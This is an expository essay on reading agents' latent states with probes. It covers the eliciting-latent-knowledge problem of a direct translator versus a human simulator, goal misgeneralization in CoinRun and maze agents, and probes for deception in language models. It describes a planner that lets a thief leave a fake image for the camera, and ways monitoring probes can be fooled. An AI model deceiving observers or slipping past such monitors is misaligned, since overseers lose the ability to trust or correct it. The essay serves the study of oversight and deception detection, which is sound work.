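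The theorem shows only that unlabelled data are not enough. In this example, where the latent state contains $u$ and $v$, a linear probe can recover $x$ from two labelled positions. Some of the mixtures the theorem allows are much more tangled and would require a more powerful decoder and more labels. Recordings of an agent also include the order of events and the agent's actions, and an experimenter willing to make assumptions about these can rule out some mixtures.

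In later experiments for *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020) trained over 52,000 models and found that labels for 0.01 to 0.5% of the images were enough to pick out good ones, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. The robot-arm experiments also suggest that a small amount of labelling helps. In a scene with three objects, the best-matching number in an unlabelled encoder had a correlation of 0.12 with one object's horizontal position, compared with 0.96 for the encoder trained on comparisons. A linear probe might have recovered the position more accurately from the unlabelled encoder, since it can combine numbers.

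### What readability costs

If there are too few labels to train a good decoder, a frozen agent still plays as well as before, and the experimenter can collect more labels later. An agent with a poorly trained bottleneck has to act on wrong information. In PixelCartPole, 300 labels left such an agent with 28% of the achievable reward. Auxiliary prediction is safer because the policy can ignore the predictions, but this also means they may not explain the agent's actions. Causal Self-Talk is meant to guarantee that they do while keeping the full latent state, but Roy and colleagues left open how well it works with few labels.

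With enough labels, designers can make an agent readable with almost no loss of reward, at least in small environments where they could list everything that mattered. The readout no longer shows what the agent would have learned from reward alone. That matters less if the purpose is to supervise an agent in use, and a bottleneck offers more control.

The list of concepts is harder to revise than the labels. With a frozen agent and stored recordings, adding a concept means labelling some frames and fitting another probe. A bottleneck agent would have to be retrained, and its existing policy would already have learned to act without the new concept, even if the agent had needed it from the start.

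## Facts that nobody can label

An experimenter who has labelled a thousand situations can usually label a thousand more like them, and the extra labels make the decoder more precise in situations of that kind. But they give no information about situations where people cannot tell what the right label is. A decoder would often be most useful in those situations, since there is little need to look for a red cube's position in the agent's latent state when anyone can see where the cube is.

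*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond kept in a vault. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video from the events that cause it, the model has to represent the theft. A decoder trained on the model's latent state could then warn people, but only if it reports the theft rather than what the video appears to show.

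### Two decoders with the same score

The argument that training may produce the wrong decoder has four premises:

1. The latent state contains the fact that people want to know, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.
2. It also contains what an observer will see, because the model has to predict the video.
3. People label only situations in which they are sure what happened.
4. In those situations, the truth is the same as what a careful observer would conclude.

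One possible decoder translates the stored fact into words. Another takes the predicted video from the latent state and works out what a person watching it would believe. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. Let $y(s)$ be the truth in situation $s$ and $o(s)$ the observer's conclusion. On $n$ labelled situations with labels $y_i$, the average losses of the two decoders are

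$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y(s_i), y_i\big) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(o(s_i), y_i\big),$$

because $y(s_i) = o(s_i)$ every time. The labels therefore give training no reason to prefer either decoder, and a test set of similar situations can't distinguish them. They disagree only where the observer is deceived or cannot see, and nobody has labels for those cases.

Mistaken labels make the problem worse. If observers mislabel 1% of the situations, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and fits every label, while the direct translator appears wrong 1% of the time.

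This argument proves only that the wrong decoder is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the model has already worked out what is happening. They still reject a method once they can describe one coherent case where it fails, because they want methods that would work for systems far more capable than today's. To judge an actual decoder, we need evidence about which of the two kinds of decoder training tends to find.

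### The coin at the wall

A grid world makes the problem easy to calculate. An agent has to reach a coin in rooms of different widths, and in every labelled episode the coin lies in the last column, against the right-hand wall. Suppose that the latent state stores the coin's column $c$ and the last column $r$. Since $c = r$ in every labelled episode, any probe of the form

$$\hat c = \alpha c + (1-\alpha) r$$

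gets every label right. With $\alpha = 1$ it reads the coin, and with $\alpha = 0$ it reads the wall. An observer who could not see the coin, but had always found it at the wall, would give the same answers as the wall-reading probe.

A single episode with the coin outside the last column distinguishes the coin-reading probe from the wall-reading probe. If the last column is 9 and the coin is in column 4, the coin-reading probe outputs 4 and the wall-reading probe outputs 9. An equal mixture of the two outputs 6.5.

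One such episode is enough to test a probe but may not be enough to train one. Suppose the agent stores the wall's position exactly but the coin's with a typical error of half a column. Reading the coin then costs a little accuracy in every ordinary episode. If the coin is five columns from the wall in $k$ of 1,000 training episodes, the expected total squared error is

$$250\,\alpha^2 + 25k(1-\alpha)^2,$$

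which is smallest at $\alpha = k/(k+10)$. With one unusual episode, $\alpha$ is only 0.09. The probe's typical error over all 1,000 episodes is then about 0.15 columns, which looks excellent, although it misses the moved coin by about 4.5 columns. With 20 unusual episodes $\alpha$ rises to 0.67, and with 90 it reaches 0.9.

Published labels can have similar gaps. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes, and trained probes to detect cheese at one position. The data consisted of 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese, and probes on the main blocks of the network were about 99% accurate. A probe that detected cheese anywhere would score just as well on these labels. Testing on mazes with cheese in other positions would distinguish the two kinds of probe.

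The agent can also learn the coincidence. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level full of obstacles, and a coin lies at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always beside the end wall, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of this experiment in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%.

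If a coin probe fails on such an agent when the coin moves, either the probe was detecting the wall or the agent hardly represents the coin. The experimenter can find out which by refitting the probe on levels with the coin in many places. If the new probe does well, the agent did represent the coin and the original labels were the problem.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Language models provided an early test of whether probes stay correct beyond their labeled examples. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, when a prompt with Bob contained an addition problem, the model was meant to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65. The researchers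 trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The model was always meant to answer the training questions correctly, so the labels could not show whether a probe had learned to track the truth or the answer the model was meant to give.

They used a version of the recovery measure, scoring each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling AUROC it closed. The floor, 0.53, came from probes trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from probes on hard questions with Alice. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. A probe trained on true labels for Bob's own questions scored about 0.86, so the models had kept nearly all of the information, and most of the shortfall came from the probes' imperfect transfer.

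The best method's results varied widely by task. It closed 92% of the gap on whether reviews were positive but only 40% on science questions. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the true answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the model's false one. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that scores nearly as well as the best one on ordinary test questions, which can be chosen without labels for the hard cases.

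These results are encouraging, but the rival decoder here reported the model's own output. A probe might avoid learning that decoder and still learn one that reports what a human would believe.

Probes were also partly right under changed conditions in more recent tests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a user's request requires. On Llama 3.1 8B, they got every part right for 94.0% of requests in the main test and 60.5% of 220 requests with misleading wording. A classifier that only counted the words in the request fell from 83.3% to 38.6%. The probes evidently used more than the wording, but judging them by the main test alone would greatly overestimate how well they handle misleading requests.

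Probes for deception in language models have had similar problems. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traces their fragility in Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. After training on varied writing styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found much less benefit from a single general probe, which raised the score by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but they chose after seeing the results, so that figure is an upper limit. Both studies could be right if changing the style leaves the deception much the same but changing the type does not. In that case, success on new styles is weak evidence that a probe will detect a type of deception nobody thought to include.

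### Preferring a simple decoder

Christiano and colleagues argue that choosing the simpler of two decoders that fit the labels equally well would favor the human simulator over the direct translator once the model is complicated enough. Preferring simplicity seems natural because the direct translator only has to look up the relevant part of the latent state, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see. But translation becomes more complicated the more the model's description of the world differs from ours. For example, a model might keep track of atoms when the question is how many people are in the room. The human simulator stays the same size however complicated the model becomes.

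They consider penalising the time a decoder takes more promising, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the model has already reached. The penalty fails if the labelled questions are so easy that simulating a person's reasoning takes hardly any time.

A linear probe cannot simulate a person, which is a real advantage. But it can read the observer's conclusion if the network has already computed it, as a language model trained on human writing or an agent rewarded for pleasing people might. In the grid world, the coin-reading and wall-reading probes are both linear. Suppose the agent stores the coin's column as $ac$ and the wall's as $br$, this time without noise. Ridge regression with a very small penalty chooses the smallest weights that fit, which gives

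$$\alpha = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

If the wall's signal is three times as large as the coin's, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the probe reads mostly the wall. Favouring small weights makes the probe rely more on whatever the network stores at the largest scale, even if the experimenter meant to decode something else.

Real linear probes can also be ambiguous. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve puzzles and found that accurate probes for mazes did not always have reproducible directions when the training was repeated. Even agreement between repeated fits would prove little here, because they could all be decoding the wall.

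### Varied labels and simulators

More varied labels address the problem directly, and they clearly work when experimenters know what to vary. With CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear in a maze version, the agent kept using the usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. These experiments varied the agent's training, and the grid-world calculation suggests that a probe's labels need variety for the same reason.

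People can extend the labels to some deceptive situations by staging them, with one person operating the vault, trying to fool the others, and then supplying the true label. A decoder that imitates an ordinary observer would get these labels wrong. But Christiano and colleagues point out that another decoder could imitate an unusually thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could invent. This second decoder would fit all the staged episodes and still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

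A simulator can supply labels that no observer could. It stores the coin's position even when a screen hides the coin, so the training data can include cases where the observer's conclusion is wrong. This removes the fourth premise and is probably the best remedy for agents in simulated worlds. The remedy fails for facts the simulator doesn't store and for tricks its designers left out. If the agent later works in the real world, its latent states may also differ from those in the simulator, and the experimenter would again need some real cases with known answers to test the decoder.

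### Checking answers against each other

A false report may contradict other reports. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a decoder's reports on two nearly identical situations, one where tampering is obvious and one where a person would not notice it. If the decoder reports tampering only in the obvious case, its reports are suspect.

In the grid world, however, a wall-reading probe can be consistent and still wrong. When the coin is in column 4, the probe's outputs would place it in column 9 and rule out column 4. Checking those outputs against later events would work better, because the game's log would show the agent collecting the coin in column 4. This check works only if the hidden fact eventually has a visible consequence.

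Mallen and colleagues tested a method that trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, compared with 75% for the best labelled method. It needs almost no labels, so the researchers could also train it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but it then closed only 15% of the gap. One benefit of the consistency requirement was that probes that did well on ordinary questions rarely switched to the model's false answers.

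More modestly, such checks can raise an alarm without determining what is true. The researchers combined the probe outputs from all layers and measured how far each question's pattern was from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The method would miss a deception that left the pattern normal, and it could raise false alarms over honest but unusual situations.

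### Changing the latent state

An experimenter who can change the coin's signal without changing the wall's can directly measure $\alpha$, the change in the probe's reading per column. The same edit shows whether the agent uses the signal. But the experimenter must first find the coin's signal, which usually takes some episodes where the coin is away from the wall.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained with cheese only in the top-right five-by-five corner of its mazes. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese even when it lay elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place,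 and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that changing just one of 32,768 activations could often redirect an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location. An edit that has little effect may therefore have missed a second copy of the fact.

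A successful edit alone does not prove that the probe reads the truth. It shows that the agent acts on the changed quantity, but that quantity might be what the observer will believe. For example, an agent that plans to make the camera image look good would respond strongly to a change in the image it predicts.

The result may also depend on which output the experimenter measures. The CoinRun agents had one output for actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest beside the end wall, with or without a coin in view. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. An experimenter who measured only the estimate would conclude that the agent was heading for the wall, but its actions fit a simpler rule of moving right.

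### How far the language-model results apply to agents

The two-decoder argument does not depend on the kind of network, so it also applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning. But the 75% that Mallen and colleagues recovered can't be assumed for these agents. Their models had learned from text about many subjects before they were trained to make Bob's mistakes, and the correct answers were still present in their latent states. An agent trained on one game may keep only the information it needed to earn reward. If the coin was always at the wall, the agent may have no separate representation of the coin for a probe to find.

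Mini and colleagues' maze agent is an encouraging case, because the channels that tracked the cheese worked far outside the corner where it was trained. However, the cheese had moved around within that corner during training, so tracking it was useful then too. In mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

When two features coincide in training, it is hard to predict which one an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes and found that shape usually mattered more. The agents also kept preferences from an earlier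 stage of training after they had trained on a new goal. These results concern behaviour, but if an agent stores the more prominent feature at a larger scale, a probe trained on ambiguous labels is likely to pick up that feature too.

Researchers have tested probes on agents under some changed conditions. Das and colleagues' question decoder stayed above chance on colour and shape pairs missing from its training, but those rooms were otherwise ordinary. On boards with no agent, the Sokoban probes produced routes that were wrong according to the labels but may have shown the network's plan. Even a case with a known label can therefore be hard to interpret when the label is only a proxy for the fact of interest.

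A probe may also fail to transfer when its agent is trained further. Bush and colleagues fitted and tested new probes for each saved copy of their agent, because the labels depended on how that copy behaved. This is the right way to study how plans develop, but it doesn't show whether a probe fitted to one copy would work on a later one. Anyone using a probe to monitor an agent that is still learning would have to test that separately.

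A direct test of easy-to-hard transfer would take little work in CoinRun. An experimenter could train an agent with coins in random places, fit a coin probe using only levels with the coin at the wall, and test it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The simulator already has the labels for those test levels, so the experimenter could withhold them from the probe's training and still use them to score it.
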